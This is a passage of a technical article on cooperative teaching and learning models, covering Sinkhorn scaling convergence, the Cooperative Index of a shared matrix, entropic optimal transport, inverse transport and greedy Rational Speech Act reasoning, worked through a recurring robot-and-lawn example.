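Guillaume Wang's papers show that this example is typical. The error here is the total amount by which the rows and columns miss their required sums after k rounds. In his first paper, Wang cites a proof by Qu and colleagues that this error can't shrink faster than order 1/k whenever a non-zero entry has to vanish to fit both priors. The best previous upper bound was of order 1/√k, under which cutting the error tenfold could take a hundred times as many rounds. Wang improved it to order (log k)/k in that paper, then removed the logarithm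 in *Sharp O(1/k) convergence rate for the Sinkhorn algorithm via a local analysis* (2026), so the upper and lower bounds are now both of order 1/k.

A zero in M isn't enough to cause this. If both priors can hold with every non-zero entry still in use, the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor each round, as it does for tables without zeros. The grass example shows how much depends on the priors. Let p be the person's prior for walking on the grass, and keep the robot's prior even. One full round then changes her chance of taking the pavement when the grass is allowed from x to (1 − p)x / (p + x), which gives these results:

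| Her prior for the grass, p | Limit of x | Distance from the limit left after each late round | Index at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 25% | 0.625 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 67% | 0.833 |
| 0.5 | 0 | approaches 100% | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 67% | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 25% | 1 |

Convergence is slow only at p = 0.5, the uniform prior that the theory usually assumes. Below 0.5, she still takes the pavement some of the time when the grass is allowed, so the entry doesn't have to vanish. Above 0.5, the entry vanishes quickly because she would like to walk on the grass more often than the rule permits, and this extra preference keeps reducing the error even when the error is small. No joint distribution fits both priors in the last two rows, yet the agents reach a perfect code sooner than at p = 0.5.

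There is also a shortcut with uniform priors. Pei Wang and colleagues show that deleting the entries that will vanish leaves the limit unchanged and restores fast convergence. One of their examples is a table with three data and three hypotheses:

| M | h1 | h2 | h3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | 1 | * | 1 |
| d2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| d3 | 1 | * | 1 |

The agents reach the limit in one round if both starred entries are deleted, but never in a finite number of rounds if either is positive. The starred entries don't affect the limit itself, because only h2 can be paired with d2, so in the limit a cooperative teacher always uses d2 for h2. A computer can find such entries with standard methods from graph theory. A person would have to see immediately that these entries don't affect the limit, without working through the rounds.

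### How many rounds a large table needs

Knight's rate describes the late rounds, but not how long it takes to reach them. He bounds the whole process for square tables in which the limit keeps every non-zero entry. The number of revisions needed is at most of order

(D + log n + log(1/ε)) / g

where n is the number of hypotheses, ε is the error we are willing to accept, and g is 1 minus Knight's rate. D measures how far the row and column factors have to move, on a logarithmic scale. The accuracy we ask for is cheap, since making ε a thousand times smaller only adds a constant to the numerator. The distance D may not be. He constructs tables without zeros for which g is always 1/2, but some entries have to change by a factor of about 2ⁿ/3. With these tables, the number of revisions needed to bring the error down to 1/n² grows in proportion to n. A thousand hypotheses could therefore require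 on the order of a thousand revisions, even though Knight's rate would suggest a few dozen.

Tables with many large entries avoid this problem. *Phase transition of the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm* (2025) proves that the number of revisions grows only with the logarithm of n when the table's density is above one half, meaning that more than half of the entries in every row and column are above some fixed size. Below one half, some tables need far more revisions. The density condition is awkward for teaching because the most useful data often rule out most of the hypotheses, and a table of such data has mostly small entries or zeros.

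Even a single revision can take a lot of computation, since it has to go through every non-zero entry. A robot that is unsure about twenty yes-or-no preferences has about a million hypotheses, and with as many possible data, the table could have a trillion entries. The theorems guarantee that the limit exists, but a robot that has to respond while the person is still walking may not have time for even the first round.

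## What the shared starting matrix decides

If the agents reach the limit and their priors are uniform, how well they communicate there depends only on M. Yang and colleagues call the Transmission Index at the limit the *Cooperative Index*. We can often calculate it without running the rounds, because the reasoning leaves certain features of M unchanged.

### What rescaling preserves

The cross ratio of two positive diagonals of a square table is the product of the entries on one divided by the product of the entries on the other. Rescaling a row or a column multiplies both products by the same number, so the limit has the same cross ratios as M.

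Pei Wang and colleagues prove that the limit is the only doubly stochastic matrix with these cross ratios. They rely on the same theorem of Sinkhorn and Knopp that ruled out two different limits, and it has a short proof. Let A and B be doubly stochastic matrices with the same positive diagonals and the same cross ratios. The product along each positive diagonal of B is then the same multiple, k, of the matching product in A. At each position where the entries a and b are positive, compute

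(b − a) × log(b/a)

The product (b − a) × log(b/a) is never negative, because its two factors have the same sign, and it is zero only if a = b. Its sum over the whole table is the total of b × log(b/a) minus the total of a × log(b/a). B is a weighted average of one-to-one codes, so the first total is an average of log k over those codes, which is log k. A is also a weighted average of one-to-one codes, so the second total is log k too. The difference is zero, so every term must be zero, and A and B are the same matrix.

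Tables with the same cross ratios can look very different, as in this pair from Pei Wang and colleagues:

| | A: h1 | A: h2 | A: h3 | B: h1 | B: h2 | B: h3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 20 | 6 |
| d2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| d3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The products along the three positive diagonals are 3, 2 and 1 in A, and 180, 120 and 60 in B. Literal agents score 0.426 with A and 0.408 with B. In the limit, agents who start from either table behave identically and score 0.472.

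Multiplying a whole row or column of M by a positive constant therefore doesn't change the limit. If people produce one datum twice as often as another under every hypothesis, this affects a literal learner's score but not the Cooperative Index. For the same reason, the designer's choice in the grass example between listing route frequencies and listing permissions affected the literal robot but not the limit. An n-by-n table without zeros has n² entries but only (n − 1)² independent cross ratios.

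### Two data and two hypotheses

With n = 2, only one number matters. Write M's rows as (a, b) and (c, d), all positive, so that the cross ratio is r = ad/(bc). The limit is doubly stochastic, so its rows are (p, 1 − p) and (1 − p, p), and its cross ratio is p²/(1 − p)². Setting this equal to r and taking square roots gives p/(1 − p) = √r, and so

p = √r / (1 + √r)

Nathanson (2018) proves the same formula in *Alternate minimization and doubly stochastic matrices* by writing down the row and column factors that produce the limit.

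A literal learner favours h1 by odds of a to b after the first datum, and h2 by odds of d to c after the second. The product of these odds is r, so √r is their geometric mean. In the earlier table where people walk on forbidden grass one time in ten, the rows are (0.9, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.5), and r is 9. A literal robot gives odds of 1.8 to 1 that the grass is forbidden after a pavement walk, and 5 to 1 that it is allowed after a walk on the grass. In the limit, both odds are 3 to 1. The recursion strengthens the first inference and weakens the second, which is why the index rose so little, from 0.595 to 0.625.

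The person's behaviour evens out in the same way. She starts at 9 to 1 in favour of the pavement when the grass is forbidden, and at even odds when it is allowed. In the limit, she favours the better route by 3 to 1 in both cases, so she walks on forbidden grass a quarter of the time instead of a tenth. The index still goes up because it doesn't measure damage to the lawn.

A two-by-two table without zeros has a high index only if its cross ratio is extreme. An index of 0.9 requires a cross ratio of about 322, and an index of 0.99 requires about 39,000.

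Larger tables have no comparably simple formula. Rowland and Wu (2024), in *The entries of the Sinkhorn limit of an m × n matrix*, prove that each entry of a three-by-three limit solves a polynomial equation of degree at most 6. After a search for the pattern that took 1.5 years of computing time, they conjecture that the degree can reach 20 for four hypotheses and 70 for five. One of their example tables has rows (3, 9, 1), (3, 2, 9) and (5, 3, 4). The index at its limit is only 0.443, even though the best code, which uses the entries 9, 9 and 5, has a product nearly four times that of the next best code.

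### When communication is perfect

Yang and colleagues' *representation theorem* states when the index reaches 1. For a square M with at least one positive diagonal, three conditions are equivalent:

- The Cooperative Index is 1.
- M has exactly one positive diagonal.
- We can reorder the rows and columns to make M triangular, with positive entries on the main diagonal and only zeros below it.

The first two are equivalent because the limit is a weighted average of codes. If two codes are drawn at random using those weights, the index is the average share of hypotheses for which they use the same datum. It equals 1 only if the two codes always match, so only one code can have any weight. Every positive diagonal of M stays positive in the limit, so M can have only one positive diagonal.

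To get the triangular form, suppose M has a single positive diagonal, and number the data so that d1 goes with h1, d2 with h2, and so on. Draw an arrow from i to j whenever di also fits hj. If some arrows formed a loop, we could reassign each datum in the loop to the next hypothesis along and get a second positive diagonal. So there are no loops, and we can order the pairs so that every arrow points forward, which makes every entry below the main diagonal zero. Conversely, a triangular table has at most one positive diagonal, because the last datum fits only the last hypothesis, the datum before it then has only one hypothesis left, and so on up the table.

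This extends the elimination in the grass example to a longer chain, and it requires many zeros. With ten hypotheses and ten data, at least 45 of the 100 entries must be zero. Literal agents need 90 zeros, because they communicate perfectly only if each datum fits exactly one hypothesis. An older measure from learning theory, the *teaching dimension*, counts how many examples a teacher needs before only the right hypothesis fits. It is infinite for the grass example, because every route permitted when the grass is forbidden is also permitted when it is allowed, so no route can rule out "allowed". Yang and colleagues point out that the teaching dimension becomes finite once the agents reach the limit.

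The sizes of the non-zero entries don't matter. If M has rows (1, 1000) and (0, 0.001), the second datum fits h2 a million times worse than the first, yet in the limit the teacher always uses the second datum to teach h2.

Most statistical models give every outcome a probability above zero. Yang and colleagues explore the drawbacks of this with a regression example, where the teacher uses data to convey whether a curve is a straight line or a parabola. Each data set consists of pairs of points at the same x, one a distance a above a central value and the other the same distance below it. The central value is 0 at x = −1 and x = 1, and Δ at x = 0. The smaller data set contains the pairs at x = −1 and x = 0, which a line fits as well as a parabola does. The larger one adds the pair at x = 1, and only a parabola can fit all three pairs closely. M contains the likelihood of each data set under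 the best line and the best parabola, assuming noise with a standard deviation of 1.

They tried a normal noise distribution, one with fatter tails, and a *compact* one, in which errors can't exceed √5, or about 2.24 standard deviations. Only the compact distribution allowed an index of 1 for every positive Δ, given a suitable a. If a is between √5 − Δ/2 and √5, every line misses at least one point by more than √5, while the parabola stays within √5 of every point. The line's likelihood is then zero, which makes M triangular.

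With normal noise, the cross ratio in this example is exp(2Δ²/3), whatever the value of a. The index is 0.67 when Δ is 2, 0.91 when it is 3, and 0.99 when it is 4. So communication is never perfect with normal noise, but it comes close once the curve bends by a few standard deviations.

Yang and colleagues conclude that designers who want people to understand a model through examples should choose models that rule some outcomes out. Pei Wang and colleagues agree, and add that they know of no principled reason to avoid zeros. But in the regression example, if a is larger than √5, the compact distribution rules out the parabola as well as the line, and the learner can't interpret the larger data set. A single measurement with a large enough error could have the same effect.

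### How low the index can go

Drawing two codes at random also gives a lower bound, which Pei Wang and colleagues prove. If M has d positive diagonals, the two draws match with probability at least 1/d, so the index is at least 1/d. The index is also at least 1/n, the score for pure guessing, because the n² entries of the limit add up to n and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal.

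The first bound is sometimes exact. In the table with rows (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1), each datum fits two hypotheses. The table has two positive diagonals with equal products, and the two codes disagree about every hypothesis. Each code gets a weight of 1/2, and the index is exactly 1/2. But for a table without zeros, d is n!, and the bound is worse than 1/n.

Counting the diagonals of a large table takes a lot of computation, so Pei Wang and colleagues offer a third bound that needs only the number of positive entries and the number of blocks the table splits into. In their example, a five-by-five table with 12 positive diagonals, this bound gives 1/6, while the bound from counting diagonals gives 1/12. The simplest bound, 1/n, is better than both at 1/5. The third bound improves on 1/n only when M has fewer than about three positive entries per hypothesis.

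### What a small error in M costs

A designer has to estimate M and will get some entries wrong. An error doesn't affect the limit if the entry lies on no positive diagonal both before and after it is corrected. Other errors matter most when they create a new code. Pei Wang and colleagues calculated that, in the table with two codes above, raising the top left entry from 1 to 1.5 moves the entries of the limit by at most 0.034. Raising the zero in the top right corner to 0.5, which creates a third code, moves them by up to 0.155.

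The limit is a continuous function of M, so a small enough error in M has a small effect on it. Idel (2016), in *A review of matrix scaling and Sinkhorn's normal form*, credits Sinkhorn with the first proof, from 1972. Pei Wang and colleagues take continuity to mean that cooperative inference is robust when the agents' beliefs differ slightly. They note that the limit is not *Lipschitz*, meaning that its change can exceed any fixed multiple of the change in M. They mention counterexamples but don't give one.

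In the grass example, let M have rows (1, 1) and (ε, 1), where ε is a small allowance for people walking on forbidden grass. The cross ratio is 1/ε, so each agent's probability of error in the limit is √ε/(1 + √ε).

| ε | Probability of error | Error divided by ε | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | | 1 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 999 | 0.998 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99 | 0.980 |
| 0.01 | 0.091 | 9 | 0.835 |

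The square root arises because the allowance makes the opposite code possible. That code uses two entries that would otherwise vanish. Their product has to be about ε, so each is about √ε.

Longer chains of elimination are more fragile. Suppose each datum fits its own hypothesis and the next one, except for the last datum, which fits only its own. This table is triangular, so the index is 1. Now put ε in the cell for the last datum and the first hypothesis. With three hypotheses, the rows are (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (ε, 0, 1). This again creates one new code, but it uses n entries that would otherwise vanish, so the error grows like the nth root of ε. With ε = 0.01, the index falls from 1 to these values:

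| Hypotheses | Index at the limit |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.835 |
| 3 | 0.708 |
| 5 | 0.593 |
| 10 | 0.526 |

With ten hypotheses, literal agents already score 0.524. A single small entry in the hundred-entry table removes almost all the benefit of unlimited recursive reasoning.

These figures assume that both agents allow for ε. If only the robot does, and the person is certain that nobody walks on forbidden grass, the pair in the two-by-two example scores 0.909 when ε is 0.01, compared with 0.835 when both do. Wang and colleagues study more general mismatches by simulation in their mathematical theory of cooperative communication.

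### What the reasoning cannot add

Suppose a robot watches someone fill a kettle, which she would do the same way for tea or coffee. Every datum fits both hypotheses equally well, so their columns in M are identical. Every revision changes both columns in the same way, so they stay identical at any depth. Assuming that she is trying to teach therefore doesn't help the robot tell which drink she wants.

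Two data with identical rows also stay interchangeable. Nathanson (2019), in *Matrix scaling, explicit Sinkhorn limits, and arithmetic*, computed the limit of a table with a 2 in the top left corner and a 1 everywhere else:

| Limit | h1 | h2 | h3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | 0.438 | 0.281 | 0.281 |
| d2 | 0.281 | 0.360 | 0.360 |
| d3 | 0.281 | 0.360 | 0.360 |

The index is 0.342, barely above the 1/3 that guessing would give. The agents would score 1 if they used each datum for the hypothesis with the same number, but nothing in M favours pairing d2 with h2 rather than h3.

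This also happens when the rows are proportional but not identical. If they are (1, 2) and (2, 4), both data favour h2 by two to one, so a teacher can't use the choice between them to convey anything. The cross ratio is 1, and the limit has 1/2 in every cell.

Even when all the data and hypotheses differ, M may give the agents no basis for choosing one code over another. In the matrix with rows (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1), either of the two codes would be perfect if both agents adopted it, but the product of the entries is the same for both codes, so the agents mix them evenly. Raising the top left entry to 1.5 makes the ratio of the two products three to two. Further reasoning doesn't change this cross ratio, and the index rises only from 0.5 to 0.502.

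## Cooperative communication as optimal transport

In 1781, Gaspard Monge asked how to move a pile of dirt from one shape to another with the least effort. In their mathematical theory of cooperative communication, Wang and colleagues show that the limit of recursive reasoning between a teacher and learner solves a version of this problem, with probability in place of dirt. The connection gives the limit a precise meaning. It also makes explicit an assumption about how often the teacher uses each datum, which is easy to miss in the original equations.

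### Moving one distribution onto another

Suppose two piles hold 3/8 and 5/8 of some dirt, and two holes have room for 3/8 and 5/8 of it. These totals are the *marginals*. A *transport plan* is a table of how much dirt goes from each pile to each hole, so each row must sum to the amount in its pile and each column to the amount its hole can hold. A *cost matrix*, C, gives the cost of moving a unit of dirt along each route. The total cost of a plan is the sum of each amount moved times its cost per unit.

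Wang and colleagues use these marginals in a small example. Moving dirt from the first pile to the first hole, or from the second pile to the second hole, has zero cost. Moving it from the first pile to the second hole costs (log 2)/3, or about 0.231, and moving it from the second pile to the first hole costs twice that. The optimal plan uses only the zero-cost routes. In larger problems, some optimal plan also leaves most routes empty, because with n piles and n holes it needs at most 2n − 1 of the n² routes.

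Finding such a plan can be slow. Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, proposed rewarding randomness in the plan, which makes the problem much faster to solve. His version minimises

(total cost) − (1/λ) × H(P), where H(P) = −Σ P log P

Here H is the entropy of the plan P, and λ sets the weight of cost relative to randomness. As λ grows, the solution approaches a minimum-cost plan. Wang and colleagues omit the minus sign from their displayed definition of H. Read literally, that definition would penalise randomness, but their results rely on the correct sign.

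With λ = 3, the best plan in the example sends some dirt along the expensive routes:

| Plan (first row; second row) | Total cost | Entropy | Cost minus a third of entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free routes only (3/8, 0; 0, 5/8) | 0 | 0.662 | −0.221 |
| Best plan (1/4, 1/8; 1/8, 1/2) | 0.087 | 1.213 | −0.318 |
| Both piles divided in the same proportions (9/64, 15/64; 15/64, 25/64) | 0.162 | 1.323 | −0.279 |

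### Why Sinkhorn scaling finds the best plan

Shifting a little dirt from the two expensive routes to the two free ones, in equal amounts, leaves any plan's row and column totals unchanged. Per unit shifted, the cost falls by log 2 and the entropy falls by the logarithm of the plan's cross ratio. At the best plan, the saving in cost must equal a third of the loss in entropy, so the logarithm of the cross ratio is 3 log 2 and the cross ratio is 8.

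The same argument applies to any two rows and two columns of a larger table, so the best plan must have the same cross ratios as the table with entries e^(−λC). It is therefore that table with each row and column multiplied by some factor. Cuturi derives the same form with Lagrange multipliers, a standard method for optimising under constraints. Only one table of this form has the required totals, and Sinkhorn scaling finds it.

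In the example, e^(−3C) has rows (1, 1/2) and (1/4, 1). Scaling the rows to sum to 3/8 and 5/8 gives (1/4, 1/8) and (1/8, 1/2). The columns now sum to 3/8 and 5/8 as well, so the procedure ends after one revision, though most tables need more.

Researchers in other fields had reached the same method in different ways. *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) traces the entropy term to economists' "gravity models" of the 1960s, and *Optimal Transport in Economics* (2026) lists about ten other names for Sinkhorn scaling, including raking and the RAS algorithm.

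### The teacher's and learner's costs

To turn communication into a transport problem, Wang and colleagues use the prior over data as the row totals and the prior over hypotheses as the column totals. Each entry of a plan is then the probability that a given hypothesis is true and the teacher uses a given datum for it. The teacher's cost is

C(d, h) = −log L(h | d) + S(d)

where L(h | d) is the learner's belief in h after seeing d, and S(d) is the expense of producing d. A datum is therefore cheap if it is easy to produce and leads the learner to the right hypothesis. The learner's cost mirrors this. It is −log T(d | h) plus an expense for the hypothesis, which depends on the learner's prior.

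Consider the version of the grass example in which people walk on forbidden grass one time in ten. After a pavement walk, a literal robot gives "forbidden" a probability of 0.643, so the cost of using the pavement to teach "forbidden" is −log 0.643. The other costs follow in the same way, if we set the expenses to zero:

| Teacher's cost | Grass forbidden | Grass allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Walks on pavement | 0.442 | 1.030 |
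| Walks on grass | 1.792 | 0.182 |

At λ = 1, e^(−C) is the literal robot's table of beliefs. Solving the transport problem therefore means applying Sinkhorn scaling to that table, which is what the agents do in cooperative inference. With even priors, the person again takes the better route three times in four, at an average cost of 0.587. Always taking that route would lower the average cost by 0.275 but also lower the entropy by 0.562.

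The equivalence also holds for unequal priors. Multiplying the learner's beliefs by the prior over data, and the teacher's choices by the prior over hypotheses, turns both tables into joint distributions. As before, the agents rescale these to fit one prior and then the other, so cooperative inference is entropic optimal transport with λ = 1, provided that some plan fits both priors.

The teacher doesn't need to know how deeply the learner reasons to compute this plan. She would reach the same plan from a pragmatic learner's beliefs as from a literal learner's, because both tables have the same cross ratios. Wang and colleagues conclude that her plan is optimal even if she misjudges the learner, but it is optimal only in the sense that it solves the transport problem. A learner who stops reasoning early may still misinterpret her.

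Hao, Jhaveri and Shafto argue in *Common Ground in Cooperative Communication* (2023) that earlier models, by assuming complete common ground, in effect describe one agent communicating with itself. With zero expenses, the teacher's costs differ from −log M only by a constant in each row, and the learner's only by a constant in each column. These constants don't change which plan is best, because the marginals fix the total mass in each row and column, so each constant adds the same amount to the total cost of every plan. Both agents are therefore solving the same problem.

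### Correcting a plan when the common ground shifts

If every entry of M is positive, the plan is a smooth function of M and the priors. Wang and colleagues prove smoothness in M, building on an earlier result for the priors. Agents who learn of a small change in their common ground can therefore update their plan with a linear step, without repeating all the rounds. They multiply the change by the plan's rate of change and add the result to the old plan.

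Suppose the person and the robot both learn that people walk on forbidden grass 12% of the time, not 10%. Under the old plan, the person takes the better route with probability 0.75. Near 10%, each extra percentage point of rule-breaking lowers this probability by about 0.0104, so a linear approximation gives 0.729 at 12%. The exact value is 0.730.

Wang and colleagues tested this on 100,000 random tables with 50 rows and between 2 and 200 columns. When they increased 3% of the entries by half the table's largest entry, the linear step was very effective at recovering the new plan. When they changed the priors instead, it helped only modestly.

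The linear step is much less reliable near zeros. In the earlier grass example with rows (1, 1) and (ε, 1), if ε rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the step predicts an error of 0.50, while the true error is 0.09. The plan may not be smooth when a zero becomes positive, since the more general form of the theorem only covers changes that leave the zeros in place. The agents also have to know what has changed, and the linear step doesn't give them that information.

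### What the plan is optimal for

With −log M as the cost and λ = 1, the transport objective is

Σ P log P − Σ P log M = Σ P log(P/M)

This is the relative entropy between P and M, which is why the limit is the closest distribution to M that fits both priors.

Wang and colleagues also describe the limit as a maximum likelihood estimate. Of all the tables we can get by rescaling the rows and columns of M, the limit is the one that best fits a sample whose totals match the priors. They conclude that cooperative communication is "provably effective in terms of maximizing likelihood of belief transmission". The likelihood here measures how well a table fits those totals, not how often the learner infers the right hypothesis. In the grass example with 10% rule-breaking, the index at the limit is 0.625, although a perfect code would fit the same priors and score 1.

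Another reading comes from *rate-distortion theory*, which studies how accurately a message can describe something when it carries only a limited amount of information. Distortion is the average error, and *mutual information* measures how much the message reveals about its source. Cuturi points out that when the marginals are fixed, mutual information equals a constant minus the entropy of the plan. Rewarding entropy is therefore the same as charging for information, and the transport problem becomes

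minimise (average distortion) + (1/λ) × (mutual information)

The distortion here is the teacher's cost, −log L(h | d). In the grass example, the person's route at the limit carries 0.19 bits of information about the rule, out of a possible 1 bit. This makes sense if precise communication takes effort, as in Zaslavsky and colleagues' interpretation of the entropy bonus, but less sense for a robot that can easily process another bit.

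Standard rate-distortion theory fixes how often each hypothesis comes up but lets the sender use each signal as often as she likes, whereas optimal transport also fixes how often each signal is used.

### The teacher has to use every datum

When the priors allow it, the teacher must use each datum exactly as often as its prior says, even if the datum is useless. Suppose a speaker wants to refer to a circle or a square, and can say "circle", "square" or "thing". With uniform priors, only one plan fits the totals and the meanings of the words:

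| Plan | Circle | Square |
|---|---|---|
| "Circle" | 1/3 | 0 |
| "Square" | 0 | 1/3 |
| "Thing" | 1/6 | 1/6 |

She says "thing" a third of the time, and the index is 5/6. If she never said it, the index would be 1. Adding nine more words that mean "thing" would lower the index to 7/12, because she would then use a useless word ten times in twelve. Raising λ doesn't help, because she has no other plan to choose.

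To make the speaker say the useless word "thing" less often, a designer has to lower its prior, because raising its expense S(d) has no effect on the plan. Adding 5 to the expense of "thing" adds 5/3 to the total cost of every plan that uses it a third of the time. For the same reason, it makes no difference that Wang and colleagues give the expense the opposite sign in an appendix from the one in their definition.

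Even then, the prior fixes how often she uses a word, regardless of how often she needs it. Suppose two objects come up equally often and each has its own word, but the second word is longer, so its prior is 0.2 and the first word's is 0.8. A sensible speaker would still use the longer word whenever she meant the second object.

If each word fits only its own object, no plan matches both priors, and the agents communicate perfectly. But if each word also fits the wrong object slightly, with an entry of 0.001 in M instead of 0, such a plan exists, and unlimited reasoning leads the agents to it. The speaker then uses the short word for the second object 60% of the time. The index is 0.625, as it was for the person who disliked wet shoes, whereas literal agents would have scored 0.998.

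This happens because the agents apply the same preference over and over. In the first round, the speaker's preference for the short word has little effect, and she uses that word for the second object only about 0.4% of the time. The listener allows for this, the speaker then applies her preference again, and the error grows about fourfold each round until the totals match the priors. Wang and colleagues' proof that small changes in M have small effects doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when a plan fitting both priors exists before and after the change.

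Ordinary speech suggests that people don't talk like this, since we use long words when short ones would mislead. Wang and colleagues compare their model with people's bets about what a speaker meant, which don't show how often speakers choose each word. The rectangle game of Shafto and colleagues doesn't settle the question either, because almost any two points on the board are opposite corners of some rectangle, so few pairs are useless. A better test would give speakers a word that fits everything equally well and count how often they used it.

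The constraint is sometimes useful. Suppose M has rows (0.9, 0.8) and (0.1, 0.2), so that the first datum fits both hypotheses best. A teacher who always chose the best-fitting datum would use it for both, and the learner would have to guess. Under the transport plan with uniform priors, she uses each datum half the time, which raises the index to 0.52. But the constraint is hard to justify as a general rule for communication, because speakers don't have to use every available word in the way that someone moving a pile of dirt has to put all of it somewhere.

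### Relaxing the common ground

In *unbalanced* optimal transport, a plan can miss its marginals at a price. *Scaling Algorithms for Unbalanced Transport Problems* (2016) extends Sinkhorn's method to problems of this kind. Hao and colleagues include such a price in a more general model of communication, where the teacher and learner may have different plans. The agents minimise the sum of three terms:

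- the relative entropy between the teacher's plan and the learner's plan, which measures how much they disagree
- (ε − 1) times the relative entropy between the teacher's plan and one in which she ignores the hypothesis
- δ times the relative entropy between how often she actually uses each datum and its prior

Here ε corresponds to 1/λ, and δ sets the penalty for departing from the prior over data. As δ goes to infinity, the teacher's plan approaches the solution of the original transport problem.

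If the speaker who can say "thing" faces a literal listener, she still says it a third of the time at ε = 1, however low δ is. At ε = 0.5, she says it 20% of the time if δ is 0, and almost 33% if δ is 10. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, she says it 0.1% of the time. Relaxing the constraint therefore removes the useless word only if she also favours the best options more strongly than proportional sampling does.

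The model of Hao and colleagues also allows the agents to know less about each other. They define common ground as two sets of plans, one that the teacher may choose from and one that the learner may choose from. Smaller sets mean that the agents assume more about each other. The original theory is the special case where M and the priors determine the learner's plan, and the teacher's plan must fit both priors. At the other extreme, the agents share only their priors, and the result depends on ε:

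| ε | What minimises the cost when the agents share only their priors |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | The teacher ignores the hypothesis and the learner ignores the data |
| Exactly 1 | Any plan that fits both priors, as long as both agents use it |
| Below 1 | Plans that link data closely to hypotheses, if the agents still roughly agree |

The threshold at 1 matches the one Zaslavsky and colleagues found at α = 1. Without a shared M, though, the agents have no basis for choosing between equally good plans.

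Hao and colleagues explored this with neural networks representing the teacher and the learner. With as many data as hypotheses (between 5 and 80) and ε = 1, different random starting points led to different shared plans. Networks that started with more concentrated choices reached a higher index. In another experiment, the teacher used 100 possible data to describe points drawn from one, three or five clusters in a continuous space. After the researchers tuned ε and δ, the learner could reconstruct the points well.

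This second setup is close to a *variational autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses its input into a code and then reconstructs the input from it. The teacher acts as the encoder and the learner as the decoder, and Hao and colleagues prove that the two agents' objective is equivalent to a version of the autoencoder's. But they trained both networks together on a single objective, so the experiments don't show that a person and a separately trained robot would arrive at the same plan. They also treat how agents establish their common ground as a separate problem that has to be solved first.

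### Recovering the costs from a plan

An observer might instead see how two agents communicate and want to infer the costs behind their plan. Chiu, Wang and Shafto (2021) analyse this inverse problem in *Discrete Probabilistic Inverse Optimal Transport*. They prove that a plan with no zeros determines the costs only up to a constant for each row and each column, because any costs with the same cross ratios produce the same plan.

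One of their examples is an observed table with rows (1, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 1). (The entries can be counts, since only the cross ratios matter.) The table has two independent cross ratios, 3/4 and 2/9. With λ = 1, these give two equations for the six unknown costs:

- C12 + C21 − C11 − C22 = log(3/4)
- C13 + C22 − C12 − C23 = log(2/9)

This leaves four dimensions of possible costs. The cost of each datum is one of the quantities that an observer can't infer from the plan. If the theory correctly describes a teacher, a robot could never learn which actions she finds tiring by watching her teach, however many times it watched.

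Chiu and colleagues deal with this by putting a prior on the costs and computing a probability distribution over all the costs that fit. A stronger prior narrows the distribution but can also make it less accurate. In a simulation with symmetric costs between ten locations, their method and an earlier one that forces costs to be symmetric both recovered the costs almost exactly. When they made the true costs slightly asymmetric, the earlier method's relative errors rose to between 0.001 and 0.01, about ten times those of their method with a uniform prior.

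Chiu and colleagues also applied the method to migration between nine European countries from 2002 to 2007. After they added 4% noise to one entry, the method predicted the original entry with an error within 1% of the average they had assumed for it. Missing entries were much harder to recover, because a missing entry leaves one of the cross ratios unknown. In one case, the method predicted 3,699 migrants, about eight times the true figure of 452. Chiu and colleagues count this as a success because the error is only 26% of the average they had assumed.

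Later work tries to make the inverse problem better behaved. *Well-Posedness and Efficient Algorithms for Inverse Optimal Transport with Bregman Regularization* (2025) considers a broader family of regularisers that includes entropy. *Learning Universal Costs via Multi-Observation Inverse Optimal Transport* (2026) infers one set of costs from several plans at once by solving a single convex optimisation problem. Using several plans can average out noise. But plans that come from the same costs and the same λ all have the same cross ratios, so additional plans don't determine the row and column constants without a further assumption.

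An observer also can't separate the costs from λ, because a plan depends only on their product. Doubling λ and halving every cost leaves the plan unchanged. Two agents who strongly favour the best option but see little difference between options can therefore produce the same plan as two who see large differences but choose more randomly.

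## What happens when agents favour the best option

So far, the agents have mostly sampled each option in proportion to how good it is. A greedier agent chooses the best option more often than that, and the greediest always chooses it. Researchers have added greediness to the model in two ways, which are easy to confuse because they give the same result in the first round of reasoning and differ only in later rounds.

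### Greediness applied once or in every round

In the transport model, the agents raise every entry of M to the power λ once, then rescale rows and columns as before. In the Rational Speech Act model, the teacher raises the learner's beliefs to the power α each time she revises. Wang and colleagues treat α as a choice of λ, which is correct for the teacher's first revision, where both methods raise a literal learner's beliefs to a power and divide by the column sums. At the second revision, the methods differ because only the Rational Speech Act teacher raises the learner's new beliefs to a power again.

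The cross ratio shows how much this matters. Take a two-by-two table with no zeros and a cross ratio of r. Raising each entry to the power α changes the cross ratio to r^α, and rescaling leaves it there. Each round therefore raises the cross ratio to the power α once more:

cross ratio after k rounds = r^(α^k)

With λ, the cross ratio is r^λ regardless of the number of rounds. Six rounds at α = 2 give the same cross ratio as λ = 64.

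Each round multiplies the logarithm of the cross ratio by α. If α is below 1, the logarithm shrinks to zero, and the learner's odds end up the same whichever datum it sees. If α is 1, the cross ratio never changes. If α is above 1 and r is not 1, the logarithm moves away from zero without limit, and the agents converge to a one-to-one code. For example, when r is above 1, the learner's odds for h1 are higher after d1 than after d2. This makes d1 the better datum for h1 and d2 the better datum for h2, and each round strengthens both preferences.

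When α is near 1, this happens slowly. At α = 0.9, the logarithm halves about every 6.6 rounds, and at α = 1.1 it doubles about every 7.3 rounds. Agents who stop after two rounds would hardly be able to tell whether α was above or below 1.

Greediness also removes the slow convergence caused by vanishing entries. In the grass example with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the teacher's error at α = 1 is 1/7 after three rounds. At α = 2, the error is 1/5 after one round, 1/37 after two and 1/1445 after three. Agents with α = 1 would need 722 rounds to reach 1/1445.

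### Amplifying a small difference

Suppose two data are nearly interchangeable. The first fits h1 better than h2 by odds of 1.1 to 1, and the second fits h2 better by the same odds. Then M has rows (1.1, 1) and (1, 1.1), and at α = 2 the odds after k rounds are 1.1^(2^k) to 1.

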